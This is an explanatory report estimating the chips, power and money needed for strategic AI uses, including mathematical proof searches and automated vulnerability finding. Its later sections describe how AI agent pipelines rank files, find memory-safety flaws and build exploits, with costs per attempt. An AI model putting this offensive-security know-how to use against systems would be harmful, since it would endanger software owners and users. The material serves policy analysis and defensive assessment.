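# How much computing strategically important uses of AI need, and which of them would show

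## From a question to chips, power and money

The compute footprint of a use of AI is the chips, power, money and time it takes. Footprints differ enormously among the uses that matter to national security. Some are searches, in which a model makes many attempts at one target and only a few need to succeed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of this kind at the research group Epoch AI. GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

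Other uses need many AI agents running continuously. An agent is a copy of a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Automating AI research might take tens of thousands of agents at once. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that two years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models.

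A $1,000 search is too small to notice in the daily business of any AI company, but a large AI workforce may not be. Whether a use stands out depends on how many chips it needs and for how long. Calculating this is mostly multiplication, but it requires some idea of what a chip does when a model answers a question.

### How a model produces an answer

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and inference is running the trained model to produce output. Models process and generate text in tokens, each about the length of a short word, and companies bill by the token.

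Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes the two stages of inference in detail. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store intermediate results in a cache. In the second, called decoding, they generate the output one token at a time, making another pass through the weights and the cache for each one.

Users can often get better answers by using more computing at this point, either by letting the model reason longer or by having it try again. This computing is called test-time compute. Both methods generate more tokens, which raises the bill.

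An agent makes many such requests in a row. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result is added to the history that goes into the next request. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has recorded coding sessions of this kind. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports sessions of up to 200 turns with a mean input of about 27,000 tokens, and its *AA-AgentPerf* gives a median output of about 150 tokens. Agents therefore read far more than they write. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent working on its task.

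Chips usually serve many requests at once. Epoch AI's example is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes. For every new token, the rack has to move all 500 gigabytes from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, which takes a little under a millisecond. A single pass can produce one token for each waiting user, so serving 500 users yields 500 tokens instead of one. This sharing, called batching, is the reason tokens are cheap. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, the gains continue up to about 870 simultaneous users per rack, at which point arithmetic becomes the limit. In Epoch AI's idealised equations, a rack with a full batch produces several hundred times as many tokens per second as it would for one user.

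A small job therefore takes a few places in batches that also include other customers' requests, rather than using its own machine.

### The conversion, step by step

The cost of a search is a product of four numbers:

Total cost = targets × attempts per target × tokens per attempt × cost per token

Searching 20 programs for flaws, with 50 attempts at each and 330,000 output tokens per attempt, would take 330 million output tokens. According to Epoch AI, $300 in the spring of 2026 bought about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, including the cost of the accompanying input. That is $60 per million output tokens for Opus and $12 for Kimi. The search would therefore cost about $20,000 with Opus and $4,000 with Kimi if both needed the same number of attempts, though a weaker model would usually need more.

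Money alone does not determine how many chips are busy at any moment. For that the time allowed has to come in:

Chips needed = tokens per second demanded ÷ tokens per second per chip

Power follows from the number of chips:

Power = chips × watts per chip, including networking and cooling

Running a chip takes more power than its data sheet lists, because the equipment around it also draws power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 1,275 watts with its share of the server, and at 1,453 watts when its share of the other computing equipment in the hall, such as network switches, is added. The newer GB200 comes to 2,090 watts with both included. Cooling and electrical losses multiply these figures by 1.1 to 1.7, depending on the building.

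At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, the $20,000 search would use about 6,700 chip-hours, enough to keep 40 chips busy for a week. Forty H100s draw 51 kilowatts in their servers, or 58 kilowatts with networking included. Cooling would bring the load at the electricity meter to between 64 and 99 kilowatts.

People often confuse three measures of AI computing: the total amount a job needs, the rate at which the job uses it, and how long the job lasts. Depending on the deadline, a job that needs 6,700 chip-hours could use 6,700 chips for an hour or one chip for about nine months.

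| Time allowed | H100s in use | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 6,700 | 9.7 megawatts |
| One day | 280 | 400 kilowatts |
| One week | 40 | 58 kilowatts |
| One year | less than one | 1.1 kilowatts |

The total is the same in every row, and so is the electricity, at just under 10 megawatt-hours. Only the first row would strain a small data centre. Searches suit the lower rows, which use fewer chips for longer, because the attempts are mostly independent and can run one after another. A standing workforce runs indefinitely, so the rate at which it uses computing matters more than any total. Running forty chips all year would cost about $1 million at the same hourly price.

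### Price and cost

The 6,700 chip-hours is best read as an upper limit, because the $20,000 is the customer's price, which also covers the provider's staff, research and profit. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models as gross margin, while Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, sells close to cost. If half of the $20,000 is margin, the search used at most 3,300 chip-hours, or 20 chips for a week.

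The weak point in this reasoning is the hourly rate of $3, which suits a small customer but is more than large buyers pay. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid an effective $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-hour in 2024, because of long contracts and cheaper chips from Google and Amazon. Dividing the full price by the lowest plausible rate, $1.50, gives a strict ceiling of 13,300 chip-hours, or about 80 chips for a week. If the provider also had the 50 per cent margin, the figure would again be 6,700 chip-hours. None of these limits holds if the provider sells at a loss.

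Estimating from the token count gives a much smaller number. Spread over a week, 330 million output tokens come to about 550 per second. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 6 billion output tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 when each request has 25,000 tokens of input. That is roughly 1,800 per second for each chip, so the search needs a third of one chip. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, each chip produces only about 150 output tokens per second, and the search needs four chips. Claude Opus 4.7 is a different model, perhaps a much larger one, so the two methods need not agree. But the answer lies between their results, and even the strict ceiling is little more than one rack.

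The same division works for whole companies. Epoch AI divided Anthropic's estimated spending rate at the end of 2024, $3.58 billion a year, by $1.95 an hour and the 8,760 hours in a year, and got the equivalent of 209,000 H100s.

### Why arithmetic alone does not settle the number of chips

That last figure is in H100-equivalents. AI companies run a mixture of chips, and a common unit makes their fleets comparable. Epoch AI divides each chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents.

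The H100-equivalent suits training better than it suits agents. An H200, for example, counts as one H100 because the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed. But *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a catalogue from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory speed of 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. This gives the H200 a considerable advantage in inference that the H100-equivalent leaves out.

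Memory matters so much because of the cache. Batching lets all users share one reading of the weights, but each user needs a separate cache. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes of cache for an input of 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, a length that coding agents easily reach, the cache grows to about 4.5 gigabytes, and about 110 such sessions hold as much data as the entire model. Longer inputs also require more arithmetic, because the model processes each token in relation to all those before it. Together these effects cut the estimated output of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips fortyfold, from 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs to 500 million with 128,000-token inputs.

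The lower figure is probably too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange, which assumes the chips process the whole input afresh. A real agent resends almost the same history with each request. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that in recorded coding sessions more than 95 per cent of the input can come from the cache. Reuse saves arithmetic, but only if the cache stays quickly accessible while the agent waits for a test to finish, so it increases the demand on memory again.

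Links between chips are the other constraint. No chip in SemiAnalysis's catalogue can hold 500 gigabytes of weights, so several chips must share the model and exchange partial results for every token. Many operators also run prefill and decoding on separate groups of chips, so the cache must move from one group to the other. When Epoch AI fitted its equations to real test runs, the chips achieved about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. The memory figure also reflects time lost moving data between chips.

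Epoch AI has since accounted for these things in its Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index in November. The choice of measure considerably affects estimates of capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that capacity for agent work grew 4.6×, while raw computing grew only 2.6×.

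### What chips achieve on agent work

SemiAnalysis measures agent work directly with its AgentX benchmark. *About InferenceX* explains that the benchmark replays recorded coding sessions with invented text. The replay preserves the lengths of inputs and outputs, the pauses between turns and the moments when one agent starts several others. The test keeps a chosen number of sessions running for at least 15 minutes and records how fast the chips respond. The full programme uses more than 1,000 chips and about 2 megawatts. That power per chip is roughly what Epoch AI's figures would suggest.

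SemiAnalysis compares the cost of running GLM 5.3 on Nvidia's GB300 and AMD's MI355X at three response speeds. The costs cover owning and operating the chips but not the provider's margin.

| Tokens per second for each user | GB300, tokens per second per chip | MI355X, tokens per second per chip | GB300, cost per million tokens | MI355X, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 17,187 | 9,599 | $0.037 | $0.043 |
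| 177 | 9,535 | 5,720 | $0.067 | $0.073 |
| 224 | 5,558 | 4,325 | $0.115 | $0.096 |

Fast answers are expensive because they require small batches. On the GB300, going from 130 to 224 tokens per second for each user cuts the chip's total output by two-thirds and triples the cost of a token. A search that can run overnight should use the slower, cheaper end of this range, or even slower and cheaper speeds. The token counts appear to include input that the chips fetch from the cache, so they are not comparable with Epoch AI's figures, which cover only output. Multiplying the GB300's output by its cost per token gives about $2.30 per chip-hour, which is less than the $3 in the worked example even though the GB300 is a much more powerful chip.

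The choice of model matters even more. At the same speed, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* reports costs from $0.002 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Nvidia's GB300 to $0.103 for Kimi K3 on the B300. Model size explains only part of this fiftyfold spread. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and GLM 5.3 has 744 billion, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro costs less than half as much to serve on the B300.

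Agents per chip is a handier measure for a standing workforce. Artificial Analysis measures it by adding agents to a system until responses become too slow. In the first results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 sustained 57.5 agents and an H200 only 1.4. A thousand agents would need 18 of the newer chips or about 710 of the older ones. The GB300 sustained about 41 times as many agents, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only about 2.5 times as fast. Some of the gap comes from software, since Nvidia tuned the GB300 system while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. Nvidia credits the fast links that join 72 chips into one system.

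Artificial Analysis bases the benchmark's headline figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt on the power of the processor and its memory alone, without networking or cooling. At the 2.1 kilowatts per chip that SemiAnalysis's figures imply, a megawatt supports about 27,000 agents, and cooling reduces the number further. The most capable models also need far more hardware per agent than DeepSeek V4 Pro, roughly ten to sixty times as much judging by Li and Bye's totals for the two kinds of model.

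All these figures go out of date quickly. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, November 2026) reported that Nvidia's newest generation of chips did more than ten times as much agent work per watt as the previous one. This is Nvidia's own result on a benchmark it chose, but even half that gain would make an estimate of chips or power based on the previous generation several times too high.

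## Hard research problems

Two of the four numbers that determine how much computing a search needs depend on how hard the problem is: the number of tokens per attempt and the number of attempts. The best evidence on both comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI models solved or made progress on hundreds of open problems, some of them famous, and OpenAI published rough costs for many of its results.

### Longer reasoning and more attempts

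A model can use more computing on a question by reasoning for longer, with each step building on the last, or by making several separate attempts, which produces several answers to choose from. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls these sequential and parallel scaling. Some methods combine the two by branching a chain of reasoning and extending several of the branches. In the paper's theory, whether sequential or parallel scaling works better depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model.

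At 100 tokens a second, a chain of a million tokens takes nearly three hours, and adding chips shortens that only a little. With enough chips, a hundred separate attempts of the same length can run at the same time and all finish within those three hours.

If only one of a hundred attempts is right, somebody also has to find it among the 99 wrong ones. Taking the most common answer works when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake, but not for a problem it solves once in a hundred tries. It doesn't work for proofs either, since two correct proofs of the same theorem may look completely different. More attempts therefore help only where there is a checker, a program or test that can distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one.

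In mathematics the usual checker is Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the spacing of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day by running several proof-checking programs.

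Without a checker, experts have to read the answers. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's February attempts at ten research problems. OpenAI first thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it. It rated at least five of its ten answers as very likely correct, while several others were still under review. Ten proofs were enough to keep the experts busy, and 300 attempts at each problem would have given them 3,000 to read.

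Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the problem mathematicians care about. That is easy when the statement is short. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement of one of OpenAI's October results takes nine lines.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

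Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Solving for k gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen confidence C:

k = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With p at 1 per cent and C at 95 per cent, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so the search needs 299 attempts. A hundred attempts give only a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. For small p, the number of attempts needed for 95 per cent confidence is approximately 3 ÷ p, which here gives 300.

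| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for 50% confidence | Attempts for 95% | Attempts for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A checker also saves money, because the search can stop at the first success. A search with a limit of 299 attempts and a 1 per cent chance of success on each will use 95 attempts on average. At an assumed $200 per attempt, the budget has to allow for $60,000, but the average cost is $19,000.

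The formula assumes that every attempt has some chance of success. On many problems a given model has none, because it lacks a necessary idea that repetition won't supply. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance per attempt on half of a set of problems and no chance on the other half. Its average chance is 1 per cent, so the formula predicts that it will solve 95 per cent of the problems after 300 attempts at each. It would actually solve just under 50 per cent, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

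Nobody can tell in advance which problems are hopeless. Three hundred failed attempts rule out a success rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but the true rate could still be 0.1 per cent or zero. In August, for example, an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it improved a related bound from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Three months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof. Outsiders do not know how much of the difference came from a better model, more computing or Alpöge's guidance.

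Attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes, because copies of one model share the same training and tend to try the same approaches. If 300 attempts at p = 1 per cent are equivalent to only 30 independent ones, the chance of success drops from 95 to 26 per cent. Different prompts, different models or hints from an expert may help more than further repetition.

Finally, a checker that makes mistakes can accept more wrong answers than right ones. If one attempt in 1,000 is right and the checker wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the bad ones, about ten wrong answers get through for every right one. Lean accepts faulty proofs so rarely that this hardly matters in mathematics. In fields where the only real test is a laboratory experiment, checker errors could matter more than the price of tokens.

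### Diminishing returns

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published in October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how much extra computing improves results, using Epoch AI's data on two Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could reason at length before answering, unlike the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. Ord assumed that Anthropic had built Sonnet 3.7 from that version through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for good answers.

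When Ord plotted scores against the number of tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points for the reasoning model lay close to a straight line, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the number of tokens by roughly the same factor. Ord then split the newer model's improvement into the gain it would show using as many tokens as the older model and the further gain from using more.

| Benchmark | Gain with the same number of tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
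|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the 28-point gain came from using up to 30 times as many reasoning tokens. That is roughly 19 points for each tenfold increase.

Repeated attempts can produce the same pattern. Suppose a set of problems is divided into four equal groups, with success rates of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent per attempt. By the formula, 30 attempts at each problem solve 31 per cent of the set, 300 solve 56 per cent, 3,000 solve 80 per cent and 30,000 solve 99 per cent. Each tenfold increase in attempts solves roughly one more group, because each group is ten times harder than the one before. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a straight line of this kind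 from a more general model of reasoning.

Ord's evidence covers only one pair of models from one company, both now old, and the shares depend on Ord's guess about which model Anthropic started from. The line also has to bend before the score reaches 100 per cent. But the basic relation was already familiar by then. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 achieved a record score on a set of visual puzzles with runs that cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, and many people concluded that strong reasoning would remain expensive.

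### What the results of 2026 cost

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made progress on 9.3 per cent of them. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 per cent of those the model tried. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

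OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, into 1 to 20 million tokens and a cost of $100 to $1,000. A single chain of reasoning produces about 1 million tokens in three hours at 100 tokens a second, so reaching 20 million would require many chains running in parallel.

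OpenAI's average covers only the problems solved or advanced and leaves out the roughly 3,600 failures. If each failure took as much computing as a success, the whole campaign cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,100 to $10,800 for each problem solved or advanced. Failures may well have run longer, since no success cut them short. Even at $10,000 per problem attempted, ten times the upper estimate, the total would be $40 million. For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

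OpenAI did not use the standard procedure for every result in the release. One exception is a paper proving that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the strip where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues infer that this result took far more than three hours. The $40 million bound does not include any such runs.

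In August OpenAI had released a smaller set of results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per solution. The estimate uses GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, although an early version of a different model, Astra, did the work. One of the ten results concerns a lattice problem related to post-quantum cryptography, the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

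The $2,000 also leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as Willison (2026) pointed out at the time. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that the campaign tried about 500 problems. If that is right and failures cost as much as successes, the campaign used $100,000 of tokens, or $10,000 per result, which is close to the upper estimate for October. Willison also mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens looking for weaknesses in cryptography.

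Checking also adds to the computing needed. The Lean work for the August results is recorded as taking one week, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

Some problems take far more computing. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can, and a version of it in Lean. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Formal verification took another 17 hours, according to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the computing cost millions of dollars, according to a secondhand summary, ClawBeat's *OpenAI's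 secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026).

Converting these sums at $3 per chip-hour gives a rough idea of how many chips are involved. In the table, the assumed cost of Navier–Stokes is $5 million and the assumed length of the October campaign is one month.

| Search | Cost | Duration | H100s in use | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten August results, successes only | $2,000 | one week | 4 | 6 kilowatts |
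| October, $1,000 per problem | $4 million | 30 days | 1,900 | 2.7 megawatts |
| October, $10,000 per problem | $40 million | 30 days | 18,500 | 27 megawatts |
| Navier–Stokes | $5 million | 88 hours | 18,900 | 28 megawatts |

Large buyers may pay half that hourly rate, which would double the number of chips if the whole sum went on computing. For the October campaign, however, the token counts suggest fewer chips. Twenty million tokens for each of 4,000 problems comes to 80 billion, or 31,000 per second over a month. At the speeds Epoch AI estimates for the open model Kimi K2.6, between 17 and 210 GB200 chips could generate tokens at that rate. OpenAI's model probably needs more chips, but the estimate in the $40 million row is very likely much too high.

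The estimate for Navier–Stokes is better supported, because it can also be calculated from the number of agents. At Artificial Analysis's rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, adjusted for the greater needs of the most capable models, 10,000 agents would need 1,700 to 10,400 GB300s, equal in arithmetic speed to 4,400 to 26,000 H100s. That is as many chips as a data centre holds, but OpenAI needed them for less than four days.

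Other developers have disclosed less. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. It implies that quantum computers answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs don't need exponentially fewer reads of the input than classical computers do. An earlier attempt, which Aaronson blogged about in 2019, turned out to be wrong (Aaronson 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*), but the proof checker Lean accepted PSI's proof. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its system, which ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day.

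PSI gives the length of the run but not its cost. If OpenAI spent $5 million on Navier–Stokes, its agents cost about $6 an hour each. At that rate, a 72-hour run would have cost PSI about $40,000 with 100 agents and $4 million with 10,000. PSI may have used fewer or more agents than that, but a startup is unlikely to have used many more than OpenAI did.

For the Riemann hypothesis, not even a run time is available. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing he used. The length of the proof suggests a minimum amount. If the model wrote each of the 17 million lines once, at an assumed 15 tokens per line, it produced about 255 million tokens. At Claude Opus 4.7's price of $25 per million output tokens, that would cost about $6,400, not counting input, the search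 or failed drafts.

These results partly fit Ord's analysis. The known costs run from $200 for an August result to millions for Navier–Stokes, and the hardest problems plausibly needed thousands of times more computing. But the results involve different problems and models, so they do not show what a tenfold increase in spending buys. Measuring that would require running one model on the same problems with several budgets.

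The October results also complicate Ord's claim about where progress comes from. A single prompt and a few hundred dollars were often enough to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years, so better models must have contributed a great deal. But a million tokens on one question is many times more reasoning than Ord studied. Models probably gained much of their ability by thinking for longer, and users hardly noticed the expense because tokens had become so cheap.

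Solving one chosen problem may take much more computing than solving some of the problems on a broad list. OpenAI could count whichever 372 problems the model solved, while a government may need one particular result. If every problem had the average 9.3 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts at any one of them would succeed 62 per cent of the time. In reality some were much easier than that, and others may have been impossible for this model with any amount of computing.

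### The yearly fall in cost

The cost of a given level of performance is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47 per cent a quarter. At that rate, about 8 per cent of the original cost remains after a year (0.53^4), a thirteenfold fall.

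In one of their examples, a score of 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question in January 2025, using a version of o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of reasoning of a given quality fell quickly, which answers the worry in late 2024 that it would stay high.

The price of reaching a given score fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for games. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

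If costs fell 13-fold a year, a $4 million campaign would cost about $310,000 after one year and $24,000 after two. This rate is only a rough guide to research costs. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. Finding a proof for an open problem involves failed attempts and formal checking, whose costs may not fall at the same rate, and investors may be subsidising some of the prices.

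Falling costs counteract diminishing returns. If each further step of difficulty requires ten times the budget, a thirteenfold annual fall in cost lets a user with a fixed budget advance a little more than one step a year. Ord was concerned that the cost of long reasoning recurs with every question. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Epoch AI accepted this logic but disputed the assumptions. For a fixed problem, Epoch AI's argument is stronger, because the recurring cost soon becomes small.

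Total spending does not necessarily fall with prices, because users do not keep asking the same questions. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare inference with coal in the nineteenth century, when more efficient engines led to greater consumption. In *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, CatalystNeuro likewise expects cheaper models to increase spending. Anthropic's total spending on computing, including training, has been growing fourfold a year while the price of any given ability has fallen sharply.

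OpenAI went from solving problems that cost $200 each in August to solving one that cost millions in September. In 2028, a rival may be able to repeat the Navier–Stokes proof for only tens of thousands of dollars, but the developer with the best model will probably be spending millions again on a harder problem.

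## Finding software vulnerabilities

Searching for security flaws is much like searching for proofs, except that a crash usually serves as the check. Many serious vulnerabilities are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. AddressSanitizer, a standard testing tool, stops the program when that happens. If a model finds an input that triggers the stop every time, the flaw is real, and no expert has to judge the model's argument.

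Anthropic has published unusually detailed costs for this kind of search. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they used it to look for unknown flaws in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.

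### How the search works

The model first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes data from the internet or handles logins may get a 5. Separate agents then start on the highest-rated files and work down the list. Giving each agent a different file keeps hundreds of copies of one model from all finding the same flaw.

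Each agent works in a sealed environment with the source code and a running copy of the program. It reads the code, identifies a possible flaw, runs the program to test for it, and repeats this until it gives up or writes a report with an input that triggers the flaw. Another agent then reads the reports and discards those describing real but trivial flaws.

The crash test is rarely wrong. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 were real. Logic flaws are harder to check. A login page that lets in the wrong person doesn't crash, so someone has to work out what the program was supposed to do.

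### What Anthropic's searches cost

Carlini and colleagues give costs for three pieces of work. The last column divides them by $3 per chip-hour.

| Task | Extent | Cost | Result | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of OpenBSD, an operating system | about 1,000 runs | under $20,000 | several dozen findings | under 6,700 |
| Search of FFmpeg, a video library | several hundred runs | about $10,000 | several important flaws | about 3,300 |
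| Exploit for a known Linux kernel flaw | under a day | under $2,000 | full control of the machine | under 670 |

The most serious OpenBSD finding was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew which of the thousand runs would succeed. Anyone planning such a search has to budget for all of them, about 400 times as much. If the "several dozen" findings numbered 40, they cost an average of $500 each. The whole search used about as much computing as the earlier $20,000 example, or at most 40 H100s for a week.

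An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to attack a system. For the Linux work, the team gave the model 100 known flaws, and it picked 40 that looked usable. More than half of its attempts to build exploits succeeded. If each of the 40 attempts cost $2,000, the average cost per success was less than $4,000.

Anthropic also runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five categories and took full control of ten programs. At the average of $20 per run for OpenBSD, this test would have cost $140,000, or $14,000 for each full takeover. The actual cost could be quite different, since a run on a single entry point may be much shorter.

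The Linux kernel was harder to exploit. Several thousand scans found flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but the kernel's other defences kept Mythos Preview from exploiting any of them remotely. Its only successful attacks started from an existing account on the machine.

A better model can reduce the cost of an exploit by needing fewer attempts. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes an Anthropic test with 50 known Firefox flaws and five attempts at each. Mythos Preview built working exploits in 181 of the 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 in two. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 95 per cent chance of at least one working exploit would take three attempts with Mythos Preview and 373 with Opus 4.6. The real difference depends on the flaw, since some of the 50 were surely easier than others. The test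 also left out the browser's outer layers of protection. Such an advantage may not last long, since later the same year Epoch AI used an open model for Firefox attacks costing about $1,000 each.

### Whether cheap models can do the same

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argues that finding flaws does not require such an expensive model. Fort founded AISLE, a company that builds AI systems for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so the argument also serves the company's business. AISLE showed eight small or cheap models the faulty function from one of Anthropic's main examples, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

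The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models fully explained it, another explained most of it, and a third classified the code as robust. The Decoder reports a similar split in tests by Vidoc, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

AISLE gave its models the relevant function, some background on how the program uses it and, in some cases, a hint about what to consider, so the models did not have to search for the function themselves. Fort acknowledges that this makes the results an upper limit on what the models would do with a whole code base, but argues that a well-built system can narrow the search before using a model to judge the code, and that cheap models can be run on all of it.

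Whether this works depends largely on how many false alarms the cheap model raises. Suppose a code base has 200,000 functions and 10 million lines, with 15 tokens per line. Having the cheap model read it once at $0.11 per million tokens costs about $17. If a $20 agent run then checks each function the model flags, the total is less than the cost of Anthropic's OpenBSD search only if the model flags fewer than about 1,000 of the 200,000 functions, or 0.5 per cent.

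AISLE's own follow-up gives some reason for doubt. When it showed models the repaired FreeBSD function, three of them reported a flaw in every run, and only one of the models tested three times was right every time. The test was especially hard because the repaired code closely resembles the faulty code and the prompt encouraged the models to look for problems. The rate of false alarms on ordinary code could be much lower.

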